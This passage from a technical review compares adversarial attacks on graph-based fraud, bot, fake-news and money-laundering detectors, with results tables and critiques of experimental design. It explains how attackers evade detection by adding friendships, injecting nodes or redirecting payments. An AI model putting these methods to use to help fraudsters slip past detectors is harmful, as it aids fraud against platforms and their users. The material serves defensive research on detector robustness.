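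A GCN of this kind learns which accounts are near known fraudsters and which are near known normal users. A collective classifier does something similar, so the LinLBP attack could transfer better to this GCN than to one with informative profiles. If fraudsters' profiles differed clearly from normal users', the target's own features would still help the GCN identify it as a fraudster after the attacker changed its edges. Profiles could also help Nettack, which can choose friends with suitable features or edit features directly. The results therefore cover only a GCN that lacks informative profiles, one of its two usual inputs.

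The fraudulent half is a copy of the normal half, so it also lacks the unusual patterns of links that a classifier could use to recognise real fraudsters.

### Nettack's degree test

Nettack normally rejects changes that shift the graph's degree distribution too far, while the LinLBP attack has no such restriction. Wang and Gong describe this check as part of Nettack and do not mention switching it off, so Nettack may have had fewer changes to choose from even with an equal budget.

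The restriction probably weakened Nettack only slightly on any single target. Zügner and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded on the surrogate with the test in place. The restriction could have had a larger effect if the changes for all targets accumulated in one graph. With 100 targets and 20 changes each, they would amount to about 1% of Facebook's 186,000 edges, and the last targets might have had fewer permitted changes than the first.

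The public code that Wang and Gong used in 2019 also had a sign error in the likelihood formula behind the degree test. Zügner and colleagues corrected the code in December 2021. The error may have made no practical difference, but nobody appears to have rerun the comparison with the corrected version.

### Nine hours and ten seconds

The LinLBP attack was about 3,200 times as fast as Nettack. Some of this difference arises because Wang and Gong wrote their attack in C++, while Zügner and colleagues wrote Nettack in Python and used TensorFlow to train the GCN.

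Most of the difference in running time is probably real, because Nettack does more work per edge. To make 20 changes at each of 100 targets, it has to score about 16 million candidate edges if each target can connect to any other node, so nine hours is about two milliseconds per candidate. For every candidate, Nettack has to recalculate part of the target's two-step neighbourhood, which is large on a dense graph. The LinLBP attack makes up to 32 million updates, with four gradient steps in each of at most ten rounds, but each update needs only a few arithmetic operations.

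Zügner and colleagues note that Nettack can score its candidates in parallel, although they timed it scoring one at a time. Wang and Gong's machine had 32 cores. If their Nettack run used only one, dividing the work perfectly among all 32 would have cut the time from nine hours to about 17 minutes, which is still 100 times as long as the LinLBP attack took.

Wang and Gong compared the attacks only on Facebook because, they write, Nettack could not handle the larger graphs. Enron has about eight times as many nodes, so Nettack would take about 75 hours there if its running time depended only on the number of candidates. That is slow but possible, so memory may have been the obstacle. A result on Enron would have been useful because the GCN ran there and an average account has only 11 friends, so 20 changes could transform its neighbourhood.

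### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

No later study appears to have tested both the LinLBP attack and an attack designed for GNNs on both families of classifier. The injection study by Xu and colleagues used the most similar data, the copied Facebook and Enron graphs, which they obtained from Wang and Gong. They tested their attack only on LinLBP and did not include Nettack or any GNN, so their results cannot confirm or contradict the 2019 ranking.

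Other later work uses label propagation to plan attacks on GNNs. Wang, who was also first author on the 2019 comparison, and colleagues compared their label influence attack with Nettack on citation graphs, but the classifiers were GNNs. The injection attack by Zhu and colleagues also targeted GNNs. *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph* also uses label propagation to plan its attack, but the attacker changes training labels instead of edges. These studies show that propagation can guide attacks on GNNs, but they do not establish whether edges chosen for a modern GNN would work against LinLBP.

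Newer attacks would remove some of Nettack's disadvantages. PGD can optimise the changes for all 100 targets together, so it could avoid giving them the same unsuitable friend. PR-BCD can search larger graphs, and the label influence attack is much faster than Nettack, so either could make a test on Enron practical.

These methods might hide considerably more than 64 of the Facebook targets from GCN. It is harder to predict whether they would also do better on LinLBP, because a more thorough search for edges that fool a GCN could find edges that work even less well against LinLBP. A repeat of the experiment would need to test Del-Add on every classifier, use several sets of targets, and test the GCN both with fixed weights and after retraining.

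## Experiments that change the classifier: robust collective methods, GNNs and hybrids

Wang and Gong varied the attack but left the classifiers unchanged. Other researchers have redesigned the classifier by training a collective classifier to account for false edges, having one learn how strongly the labels of linked nodes are correlated, or combining label propagation with a GNN. If a redesigned classifier loses little accuracy under attack, it may be robust, or the attack may have been designed for a different classifier.

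### Training an associative Markov network against edge changes

Torkamani and Lowd's attack on the associative Markov network (AMN) did not change the edges. In *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) consider an attacker who can delete a limited number of edges at test time. In the stronger version, the attacker can also add a limited number of edges between nodes with different true labels. In the earlier example, the AMN labels pages A and B as spam because the link between them is worth 1, while B's own attribute favours "normal" by only 0.5. If the attacker deletes the link, the AMN labels B as normal.

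The attacker maximises the same quantity as in Torkamani's attack, namely the score of a wrong labelling minus the score of the true one, plus the number of errors. The difficulty comes from the edges. Let y_i^k be 1 if node i gets label k, and e_ij be 1 if the edge between i and j remains. The edge earns its bonus w^k only if both nodes get label k and the edge remains, so the objective contains the product

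w^k y_i^k y_j^k e_ij

Maximising a sum of such products over yes-or-no variables is a non-linear integer program, which is too slow to solve during training. Zhou and Vorobeychik replace each product of the three variables with a new variable z_ij^k that may not exceed any of them:

z_ij^k ≤ y_i^k, z_ij^k ≤ y_j^k, z_ij^k ≤ e_ij

Since the bonus is never negative, the best choice of z is the smallest of the three variables, which equals their product when all are 0 or 1. Allowing fractions then turns the problem into a linear program, which can only overstate what the attacker can achieve. For instance, if all three variables are 0.5, their product is 0.125 but z can be 0.5.

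An ordinary AMN learns its weights by minimising ½‖w‖² + Cξ, where C is a constant and ξ must be at least as large as the attacker's objective for every wrong labelling of the unaltered graph. In the robust version, this constraint must also hold under every permitted set of edge changes, which puts the attacker's maximisation inside the operator's minimisation. Zhou and Vorobeychik replace the attacker's linear program with its dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. The result is a single convex quadratic program that standard solvers can handle. Because the linear program overestimates the attack, the operator minimises an upper bound on the true training objective.

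For deletions, they prove that the minimum of this bound exceeds the true minimum by at most

(K + 3)/(K + 4) × C|E|ε

where K is the number of classes, |E| the number of edges and ε the largest edge weight in the truly optimal network. The limit grows with the number of edges, so it promises little on a large graph, and the case for the method depends on experiments.

Zhou and Vorobeychik tested the robust AMN on four graphs with 852 to 1,192 nodes and two classes, using half of each graph for training. Two were subsets of the citation graphs Cora and CiteSeer. For the other two, Reuters and WebKB, they linked each document to the three with the most similar text. They tuned it against a simulated attacker who could change 10% of the edges.

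After a small share of edge changes, the ordinary AMN did worse than a linear classifier that ignores edges. The robust AMN lost accuracy much more slowly and stayed more accurate than the linear classifier in every setting, even with a relatively large share of the edges changed. The attacks did more damage when Zhou and Vorobeychik gave the AMN fewer features, since it then depended more on the edges.

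### The robust AMN against a GCN

Zhou and Vorobeychik also claim that the robust AMN is much more robust than state-of-the-art deep learning methods. They compared it with an ordinary GCN and a GCN with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on graphs that an attack had altered. Their main attack was the strongest version of Metattack, the poisoning attack on GCNs. They used it to alter the training and test graphs separately, then trained the robust AMN on the altered training graph and tested it on the altered test graph.

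Over a range of budgets, the robust AMN's accuracy hardly changed, while the GCN's fell sharply, and adversarial training did not prevent this. Zhou and Vorobeychik report these accuracies only as curves, so there is no exact figure for "much more robust". The next table shows the attacks each classifier faced, except random edge changes.

| Classifier | Attack designed for it | Attack designed for another classifier |
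|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AMN | AMN edge attacks | None |
| Robust AMN | AMN edge attacks, in the separate test above | Metattack |
| GCN | Metattack | AMN edge attack |
| GCN with adversarial training | None | Metattack, designed for the ordinary GCN |

In the direct comparison, the attack was designed for the GCN and only transferred to the robust AMN. Attacks on GCNs may transfer poorly to collective classifiers in general. In Wang and Gong's test, Nettack hid only 13 to 33 of 100 targets from four undefended collective classifiers. An ordinary AMN might therefore have withstood Metattack too, in which case the robust training would explain little of the result, but Zhou and Vorobeychik did not test this.

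The two methods may also have been trained on different numbers of labels. The AMN's training objective uses the true label of every node in the training graph, which has 431 documents on Reuters. The GCN learns from labelled nodes in the graph it classifies. Zhou and Vorobeychik describe a split with 10% of nodes for training, which would give the GCN about 43 labelled documents.

Transfer in the other direction was more successful. The AMN edge attack also did considerable damage to the GCN, although Metattack was much more effective on Cora and CiteSeer. This agrees with the 2019 finding that an attack on collective classification can carry over to a GCN. The attack probably transfers because the attacker adds edges only between nodes with different true labels, which misleads any classifier that has learned to expect linked nodes to share a label.

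On unaltered graphs, the GCN was slightly more accurate on WebKB, and the robust AMN was more accurate on Reuters, where about 10% of the links join documents with different labels. When Zhou and Vorobeychik removed such links at random, the GCN improved, and on WebKB it became clearly more accurate than the robust AMN. The robust AMN is therefore somewhat less accurate than the GCN when nearly all links join nodes with the same label.

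### Markov random fields with learned coupling

An AMN is a kind of Markov random field, a model in which the probability of a labelling is a product of one factor for each node and one for each edge. Its edge factors can only reward neighbouring nodes for having the same label. In *Semi-Supervised Node Classification on Graphs*, Wang and colleagues use a more general version that learns a weight for each edge and a coupling matrix, which gives the strength of association between each pair of labels. Logistic regression on each node's features supplies the node factors, and linearized belief propagation computes the labels.

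They compared this method with GNNs on three citation graphs, using 20 labelled nodes per class, and on NELL, a knowledge graph with 65,755 nodes and 210 classes, using one labelled node per class. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Classifier | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | NELL | Time on NELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov random field, learned coupling | 83.3 | 72.2 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 50 s |
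| Markov random field, constant coupling | 80.9 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 58.8 | 8 s |
| GCN | 82.3 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 59.6 | 304 s |
| GraphSAGE | 81.1 | 66.4 | 75.7 | 57.4 | 196 s |
| GAT | 82.4 | 70.8 | 75.5 | 57.8 | 2,115 s |

On the citation graphs, learned coupling beat the best GNN by 0.8 to 1.3 points. These leads are small, since the standard deviation of the GNNs' accuracy on Pubmed was as high as 3.2 points between runs. The lead of 5.1 points on NELL is more convincing. Wang and colleagues could not run the GNNs on the social networks because their machine had too little memory. On Twitter, they could only show that learned coupling was more accurate than constant coupling (74.8% versus 68.7%).

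These results all come from unaltered graphs, so they are evidence about accuracy, not robustness. The learned weights might help against evasion. On Twitter, edges between accounts with the same label had an average weight of 0.60, compared with 0.33 for edges between a fake account and a genuine one. If a fake account's new edges to genuine accounts also received the lower weight, they would count for less.

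But the method sets these weights partly from its own predictions, giving an edge more weight when the predicted labels at its two ends are compatible. Once the new friendships have made a fraudster look normal, the method may strengthen them because they appear to connect normal users. JWP learns its weights in a similar way, and the LinLBP attack still hid 93 of 100 connected targets from it on Facebook.

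### Using known labels at prediction time

A GCN, unlike LinLBP, uses the known labels only in training. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested hybrids that also use them at prediction time. The GNN first predicts class probabilities for every node. Label propagation then spreads them along the edges:

F^(t) = αSF^(t−1) + (1 − α)Y

F holds each node's class scores. Y holds the label of each labelled node and the GNN's predicted probabilities for the others. The entry of S for two neighbours is one over the square root of the product of their degrees, and α determines how much a node's scores depend on its neighbours' scores.

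Suppose a fraudulent account has three friends labelled fraudulent, and then befriends a normal account whose unusual features make the GCN give the target a 90% probability of being normal. Each of the four friends has four friends, and α is 0.7. After one round, the target's score for "fraudulent" is 0.7 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.555, against 0.445 for "normal", so the known labels correct the GCN's mistake. But if the target befriends a second normal account like the first, the scores become 0.50 for "fraudulent" and 0.58 for "normal", and the hybrid labels the target normal.

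Gosch and colleagues tested the hybrids on synthetic graphs with 1,000 nodes in two classes. Each node had, on average, about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other. K is the distance between the average features of the two classes, in standard deviations, so the features are uninformative when K is small. The table gives accuracy before any attack, in per cent. "Features only" is a neural network that ignores the edges.

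| Classifier | K = 0.5 | K = 1.5 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5 | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| GCN + label propagation | 86.1 | 89.8 | 93.2 |
| Features only + label propagation | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.2 |
| Best possible classifier | 90.3 | 93.1 | 97.4 |

The known labels helped the GCN greatly when the features were weak, but lowered its score by about a point when the features were strong. In these tests, however, at least 80% of the existing nodes had known labels. In Wang and Gong's Twitter graph, the classifier receives 6,000 labels for 21 million accounts, so a typical account has no labelled friends and the gain would probably be much smaller.

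Gosch and colleagues could calculate the best possible classifier because they knew the probabilities that generated the graphs. Two nodes of the same class are 4.2 times as likely to be linked as two of different classes. Each labelled neighbour therefore multiplies the odds that a node belongs to the neighbour's class by 4.2, however many other neighbours the node has. In these graphs, the best way to use labelled neighbours is to add a constant amount of evidence for each edge, as LinLBP does, rather than average over the neighbourhood.

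#### Which classifier withstood the attacks better?

Among the classifiers that use edges, the features-only network combined with label propagation was the most robust to Nettack at every K up to 3. Adding label propagation to a GNN also often made it more robust. However, Nettack computes its changes on a linear GCN, which is a poor model of both the features-only network and label propagation.

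One of the strongest attacks in the study was GR-BCD, a greedy variant of PR-BCD that uses the gradients of the classifier under attack. Gosch and colleagues ran it on several GNNs, with and without label propagation, but not on label propagation alone or on the combination they found most robust. That finding therefore comes from attacks that were not designed for the combination.

Weak attacks can even reverse the ranking. Gosch and colleagues also linked targets to random nodes of the other class. Label propagation was by far the least robust method when measured by how many such changes it took to flip a prediction. But some of these changes also altered the target's most probable class given the new edges, so the old label was no longer correct. When they counted only changes that left the most probable class the same, label propagation was the most robust method at K up to 0.5.

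A classifier is called over-robust if it keeps its old prediction after the most probable class has changed. The attack used to measure this linked each target to the nodes of the other class whose features were most similar to its own, making at most as many changes as the target had edges. At K = 0.5, over-robustness made up 30% of the GCN's measured robustness, compared with 21% for the GCN with label propagation and 14% for label propagation alone.

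A similar test on real citation graphs shows how much the choice of attack matters. Label propagation's prediction flipped after fewer than half as many changes as the GCN's, although its accuracy was at most four points lower. The new neighbours had features much like the target's, so they had little effect on the GCN's prediction. Label propagation ignores features, so this similarity did not reduce the new neighbours' effect. On Cora-ML, the GCN's prediction for a typical node with one edge withstood more than ten of these changes, whereas Nettack needed only about three changes on average to make its surrogate misclassify the target.

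The term "over-robust" can be misleading in fraud detection. Gosch and colleagues treat a node's correct class as partly determined by its edges. This makes sense for an account that a fraudster has hijacked, since its new connections may be the first sign that it has become malicious. Gosch and colleagues suggest label propagation as a defence in that case. But a fraudster who befriends 20 normal users is still a fraudster, so the operator wants the classifier to keep the label "fraudulent", even if "normal" is now more probable under a model of the graph.

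### Certificates for one shared graph

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe. A robustness certificate proves that no permitted change can alter a prediction. The simplest way to certify many predictions is to certify each node separately and count the successes. This count is valid but too pessimistic, because certifying nodes separately allows the attacker a different altered graph for each one.

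Suppose six target accounts form three pairs in distant parts of a graph. An attacker can cut only two edges per graph, and cutting two edges near a pair makes the classifier mislabel both of its accounts. If he gets a fresh copy of the graph for each target, he succeeds against all six. On one shared graph he can attack only one pair, so he succeeds against two. Counting the targets separately therefore overstates the joint damage by a factor of three.

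The changes can also conflict. If one target evades detection only when accounts u and v are friends, and another only when they are not, no single graph lets both targets evade detection, however large the attacker's budget.

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, introduced the first certificate that requires one shared graph. "Collective" refers to this requirement and has nothing to do with collective classification. They start from an existing certificate for single nodes, which gives, for each node n, the smallest number of changes p_n at which it can no longer guarantee the prediction. For changes to node features, the attacker then solves

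maximise Σ t_n, subject to Σ_m ψ_nm b_m ≥ p_n t_n for every target n, and Σ_m b_m ≤ r

Here b_m is the number of changes at node m, and r is the total budget. ψ_nm is 1 if node m can influence the prediction for n and 0 otherwise. Setting t_n to 1 means that the prediction for n might change, which is allowed only if at least p_n changes fall within the part of the graph that influences n. Targets not counted in the maximum are safe. Allowing fractional values makes the problem fast to solve and can only overstate the attack's effect, so the guarantee remains valid.

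For a GCN on Citeseer, certifying nodes together instead of separately raised the average number of feature deletions the certificate could tolerate from 7 to 352. Separate certification assumes that every deletion could affect each node's prediction, but in a graph of 2,110 nodes, most deletions are too far from a given node to affect it. The certificate can also include limits on what the attacker changes at each node. On Cora-ML, allowing the attacker to delete at most one edge per node more than doubled the share of certified nodes at a budget of 1,000 deletions.

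The certificate relies on each prediction depending on only part of the graph, a serious limitation for fraud detection. An attacker who can add edges can bring any node within two steps of any target, so every node may influence every prediction, and the method does no better than the separate count. Schuchardt and colleagues consider edge additions less relevant in practice. That is hard to accept for social networks, where fraudsters can send friend requests freely and attacks on both families of classifier mostly add edges.

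*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) covers edges added through node injection. It computes an upper limit on how many predictions an attacker can change with one shared set of injected nodes. The exact problem is a quadratic program with binary variables, which is too hard to solve directly, so this method also relaxes it to a linear program. It certified more nodes, and for larger attacks, than earlier methods.

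Schuchardt and colleagues tested their method on five kinds of GNN but no collective classifiers. The method would not help LinLBP, even if the attacker could only delete edges, because in a connected graph every edge can affect every account's score.

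## Tests on data from real platforms

A few studies simulate attacks on data that contains real malicious nodes: accounts that Twitter suspended, news that fact-checkers rated false, or insurance claims recorded as fraudulent. By contrast, the fraudulent accounts in Wang and Gong's Facebook graph are copies of genuine ones, and the citation graphs used for most results on GNN attacks contain no fraud.

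### The LinLBP attack on Twitter

Wang and Gong also ran the LinLBP attack on their Twitter graph (21 million accounts and 265 million edges), where the 145,183 suspended accounts count as fraudulent. As on the other graphs, the attacker had 100 targets and was allowed 20 changes for each. The table gives the FNR on the targets, and its last three columns show the results of the LinLBP attack.

| Targets | No attack | Del-Add attack | Equal cost | Uniform cost | Graded cost |
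|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Connected | 0 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Close | 0 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The attacker never made more than 2,000 changes, fewer than one for every 100,000 edges in the graph. Graded costs, which assign a high cost to links with uncompromised normal accounts, lowered the FNR by only 3 or 4 points, compared with 18 to 27 points on Facebook. The attacker had 100 compromised normal accounts on each graph, although Twitter has more than 2,000 times as many accounts. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need more compromised accounts on a larger network if the number of targets stays the same.

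The same edges also worked against other collective classifiers. Each range in the next table covers the three ways of selecting targets.

| Classifier | No attack | Equal cost | Uniform cost | Graded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JWP | 0 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.76–0.83 |
| LBP | 0–0.01 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Random walk | 0.01–0.03 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.69–0.78 |

Wang and Gong give no Twitter results for GCN or the embedding methods, and they could not run Nettack on any graph larger than Facebook. At its Facebook speed of about two milliseconds per candidate edge, Nettack would need nearly three years to score the candidates for 100 targets on Twitter. Dividing the work perfectly among 32 cores would cut this to about a month. The Twitter results confirm that the LinLBP attack works against collective classifiers when the fraudsters are real, but they provide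 no evidence about GNNs or how LinLBP compares with Nettack.

### How good was the detector before the attack?

An FNR of zero without an attack is surprising on this graph. When Wang, Jia and Gong tested constant edge weights on Twitter in their paper on JWP, a random fraudulent account ranked above a random normal one only 64% of the time. If a classifier with this ranking flags every fraudulent account, any normal account it doesn't flag must rank below all the fraudulent ones. At most 64% of normal accounts can do so, so the classifier must also flag at least 36% of normal accounts, which on this graph would be more than 900,000 active accounts.

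Wang and Gong do not report how many normal accounts LinLBP flagged on Twitter, and their settings may have differed from those in the JWP paper. But if the number was close to 900,000, no operator could suspend every account with a positive score. The operator would have to investigate the highest-ranked accounts first, and a fraudster would only need to lower his score enough to drop out of that group. Most fraudsters might not need an attack at all, because in the earlier test of SybilSCAR, the 10,000 most suspicious accounts included about 9,580 real Sybils, only about 7% of the number of suspended accounts in this graph.

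Suspension is also an imperfect label for fraud. Wang and Gong treat every active account as normal, so they mislabel the fraudsters Twitter has not caught, who are the best at evading detection. Twitter also suspends accounts for reasons such as harassment, so some accounts labelled fraudulent may belong to real people with ordinary friendships.

These errors affect the attack as well as the detector. Some of the "normal" accounts that the attacker befriends may be undetected fakes, which might accept a friend request more readily than real users would. Links to them would then be easier to get than the graded costs imply. They would also be less reliable, because Twitter could later suspend those accounts.

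Wang and Gong found similar patterns on Twitter and Epinions when the attacker had only partial knowledge. They still assumed that the attacker knew every fraudulent account on both platforms, although the suspended accounts on Twitter almost certainly had many unrelated owners.

### Hiding fake news by sharing real news

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, attacked GNNs that classify news posts by who shared them. (This is not the Wang who built the LinLBP attack.) Each graph links Twitter users to the posts they shared, and the labels come from two fact-checking sources. The Politifact graph has 276,277 users, 581 posts and about 1.1 million shares. The Gossipcop graph has 565,660 users, 10,333 posts and about 3.1 million shares.

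The attacker controls some users and can make them share more posts, but cannot delete shares or edit the news. The attacker knows the whole graph, the features, the labels and the type of GNN, but not its trained weights, which stay fixed during the attack. In an indirect attack, accounts that have already shared the target post then share other posts. For example, if an account has shared one fake and one real story, half of its shares are fake. After it shares three more real stories, a fifth are fake. The GNN passes this change through the account to the fake post.

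Wang and colleagues divided the attacker's accounts into three groups with different budgets. On Politifact, the attacker had 100 "bots" with one new share each, 50 "cyborgs" (partly automated accounts) with three each, and 20 "crowd workers" with five each, for a total of 350 new shares for 62 target posts. On Gossipcop, the total was 3,000 new shares for 1,547 targets. A separate reinforcement learning agent chose each group's shares, using the same kind of label-based reward as RL-S2V.

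The table compares the percentage of posts misclassified under the indirect attack on fake news, with randomly chosen shares, and with no attack. The no-attack figures cover real and fake posts together.

| Detector | Politifact, no attack | Politifact, random | Politifact, learned | Gossipcop, no attack | Gossipcop, random | Gossipcop, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 13 | 45 | 92 | 17 | 28 | 64 |
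| GAT | 14 | 14 | 33 | 16 | 6 | 21 |
| GraphSAGE | 20 | 13 | 28 | 12 | 25 | 36 |

GCN was by far the most vulnerable detector. The results on GAT and GraphSAGE are harder to judge because Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the target posts each detector misclassified before the attack. Some of the 28% on GraphSAGE, for example, may be errors it would have made anyway.

Widely shared posts were much harder to hide. When the attack on GCN used only crowd workers, it succeeded for 30% of Politifact's fake posts with fewer than ten shares, but for only 6% of those with 100 or more. On Gossipcop, the rates were 22% and 2%. The attack could still help a new post avoid early detection, before it has spread widely.

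The definitions behind these crowd worker results conflict when the target is fake. Wang and colleagues define crowd workers as users who have shared only real news, and an indirect attack as one by users who have already shared the target. An account that has shared a fake target cannot be a crowd worker, and the paper does not explain how these attacks worked.

Wang and colleagues picked the controlled accounts at random according to how many posts each user had shared, so a "bot" is just a user with one recorded share. These accounts were not known bots or paid workers. The posts and sharing patterns are real, but the attacker's control over the accounts is an assumption.

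### Fraud gangs that inject nodes

Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, study an attacker who wants to hide a whole group of fraudulent nodes from a detector. Their attack, MonTi, injects new nodes. The attacker knows the original graph and some of the labels but can't see the detector, so he trains a surrogate model. The detector's weights stay fixed.

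Choi and colleagues used three graphs. GossipCop-S has 16,488 news articles, 3,898 of them fake, and links articles that the same group of users tweeted. YelpChi has 45,900 reviews, 6,656 of them fraudulent. LifeIns, from an unnamed insurance company, has 122,792 medical insurance claims, 1,264 of them fraudulent. They grouped the fraudulent nodes into gangs using metadata or existing links, so the gangs are plausible, but their members are not known to have worked together.

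The attacker may inject nodes equal to 5% of the gang's members and direct neighbours combined on GossipCop-S and YelpChi, or 20% on LifeIns, up to a cap based on the average gang. A GossipCop-S gang with 200 members and neighbours can therefore inject ten articles. Each article can have about 47 links on average, or fewer if the gang's own articles have fewer.

MonTi generates all the new nodes together, whereas many injection attacks add one node at a time and give each the same number of links. It first selects promising nodes near the gang, then uses a transformer, a neural network that compares all its inputs with one another, to choose the new nodes' features and links. Every new node gets at least one link to a gang member, and MonTi distributes the remaining links where they seem most useful.

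The next table shows the FNR (the percentage of gang members labelled benign) before and after an attack planned on a GCN. CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA are GNNs designed for fraud detection, where fraudulent nodes often have benign neighbours.

| Detector | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.7 → 92.6 | 87.1 → 92.2 | 27.7 → 99.5 |
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 → 88.4 | 29.8 → 55.6 | 16.4 → 18.6 |
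| PC-GNN | 55.6 → 89.4 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| GAGA | 21.7 → 41.3 | 28.0 → 29.6 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

The FNR after the attack can be misleading without the FNR before it. On YelpChi, GCN missed 92% of the gang members after the attack, but it had missed 87% before it. On LifeIns, the attack hid nearly every target from GCN but raised the FNR of the three fraud detectors by only 2 to 12 percentage points. An operator who tested only GCN would greatly overestimate the danger to those detectors.

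The attacker sometimes did better with a surrogate of a different type from the detector. On YelpChi, MonTi reached an FNR of 55.6% against CARE-GNN with a GCN surrogate, but only 31.9% with a CARE-GNN surrogate. Against PC-GNN, it reached 94.2% with a GCN surrogate and 69.9% with a PC-GNN surrogate. This may be because CARE-GNN and PC-GNN filter or sample neighbours, which makes it harder for the attacker to learn from them which changes would help. Attacks can therefore transfer well between classifiers, even when the classifiers treat edges differently.

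Larger gangs were easier to hide. On GossipCop-S, the FNR on CARE-GNN rose from 48.0% to 58.7% for gangs with at most ten members and neighbours, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for those with more than 1,000. Choi and colleagues see this as a sign that large gangs are especially dangerous, but the budget also grows with the gang, and a gang in the smallest group can inject only one node. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of gang size from that of budget.

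The attack on GAGA depended heavily on the new nodes' features. In a separate set of runs on GossipCop-S, the full attack raised GAGA's FNR from 21.7% to 43.7%. The FNR reached only 25.7% when the features were copied from random real articles, but it still reached 39.3% when the links were random. LinLBP in its basic form ignores features, so this attack would probably do little against it. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues, in their study of fake news, tested a collective classifier.

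MonTi also chooses links more freely than some real attackers could. In LifeIns, links between claims represent relationships that insurance experts defined in advance. To create a link, a fraudster has to submit a claim whose details produce that relationship, and those details may conflict with the features MonTi has chosen for the claim.

### Newer attacks on bot and money-laundering detectors

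*RoBCtrl* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines fake profiles with new links to attack GNNs that detect social bots. It generates the profiles by adding noise to real users' features and training a neural network to remove it, which produces slightly altered copies of those users. Reinforcement learning agents then decide which controlled accounts to link to the targets. The attacker does not know the detector's design and uses a standard GNN as a surrogate. Yang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for assuming access to the entire network, but their own attacker can see all posts, profiles and friendships.

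The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes another black-box attack, which hides a fake account by injecting nodes. The attacker trains a substitute GNN on public account details and the graph.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) covers money laundering. Each edge is a payment, and the attacker can redirect it to a different recipient. Two accounts may have many payments between them, and PGD's usual single entry per pair of accounts can't represent a change to just one payment. Heijmans and colleagues instead give each payment a probability of being redirected and a set of probabilities for its possible new recipients.

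Suppose a payment has a 40% chance of being redirected, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for two new recipients. During the search, the original recipient therefore has a weight of 0.6, and the new ones have weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The attacker then adjusts these weights and converts them into discrete changes, as in PGD. The attack penalizes changes to the number of two- and three-account cycles, such as money moving from A to B to C and back to A, because a bank could monitor those counts.

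Heijmans and colleagues report that these attacks damaged detection much more than simpler changes did, and that training on altered graphs made the detectors more robust. As a worst case, they assume an attacker who knows the detector's weights and can redirect anyone's payments. A real launderer controls only some of the accounts and needs to get the money back, so redirecting a payment to an innocent stranger might fool the detector but lose the money. They call their money-laundering data "realistic", but it may not consist of records of real payments.

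*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) also relies on simulated fraud, in this case to test a defence that detects injected nodes. It defines several kinds of camouflage. In one, a fraudulent node keeps its suspicious features but links to the ten legitimate nodes with the most neighbours. This is similar to befriending the hub in the earlier example, which works better against LinLBP than against a one-layer GCN.

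### Which classifiers do platforms use?

Wang and Gong cite at least four collective classifiers that companies had deployed by 2019. Polonium and Aesop detect malware using LBP, while SybilRank and Íntegro detect fake accounts using random walks. None of them is LinLBP, so the Twitter results most relevant to these systems are those for LBP and random walks. The LinLBP attack had an FNR of 0.72 to 0.82 on LBP and 0.69 to 0.82 on the random walk method.

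Even these results may not apply to Íntegro, which Wang and Gong did not test. Íntegro predicts which users are likely to befriend fake accounts and gives those users' edges less weight, so the friendships that are easiest for a fraudster to get may also be the least useful. Wang and Gong also did not test a malware graph. If an edge means that a computer has a certain file, the attacker adds edges by getting his file onto more computers, which is quite different from sending friend requests.

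It is less clear how far GNNs have replaced these systems. Heijmans and colleagues call GNNs the leading tool for detecting money laundering, and Yang and colleagues call them the most advanced way to find bots. Wang and colleagues refer to "many deployed GNN-based fake news detectors" but do not name a platform that uses one. Popularity in research is weak evidence of use in practice, especially in finance. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that fraud and money-laundering controls must produce decisions that auditors can check, which limits how freely companies can deploy opaque models.

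### Recorded data and live detectors

In all of these studies, the researchers altered a stored copy of a graph and ran a classifier on the result, rather than attacking a detector in use on a platform. This shows what the classifier would do if the attacker got every edge he wanted, but it leaves out users who refuse requests, staff who review suspicious accounts, and signals missing from the graph, such as IP addresses. Yang and colleagues add that querying a live detector many times could get the attacker's accounts suspended.

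Recorded data show that real fraudsters mix with normal users. Choi and colleagues describe fraudulent nodes that link to benign ones or copy their features, and many edges in the Twitter graph join suspended accounts to normal ones. But we can't tell from these edges why the fraudster made them, because a scammer who befriends strangers to sell them something leaves the same kind of edges as one trying to fool a classifier.
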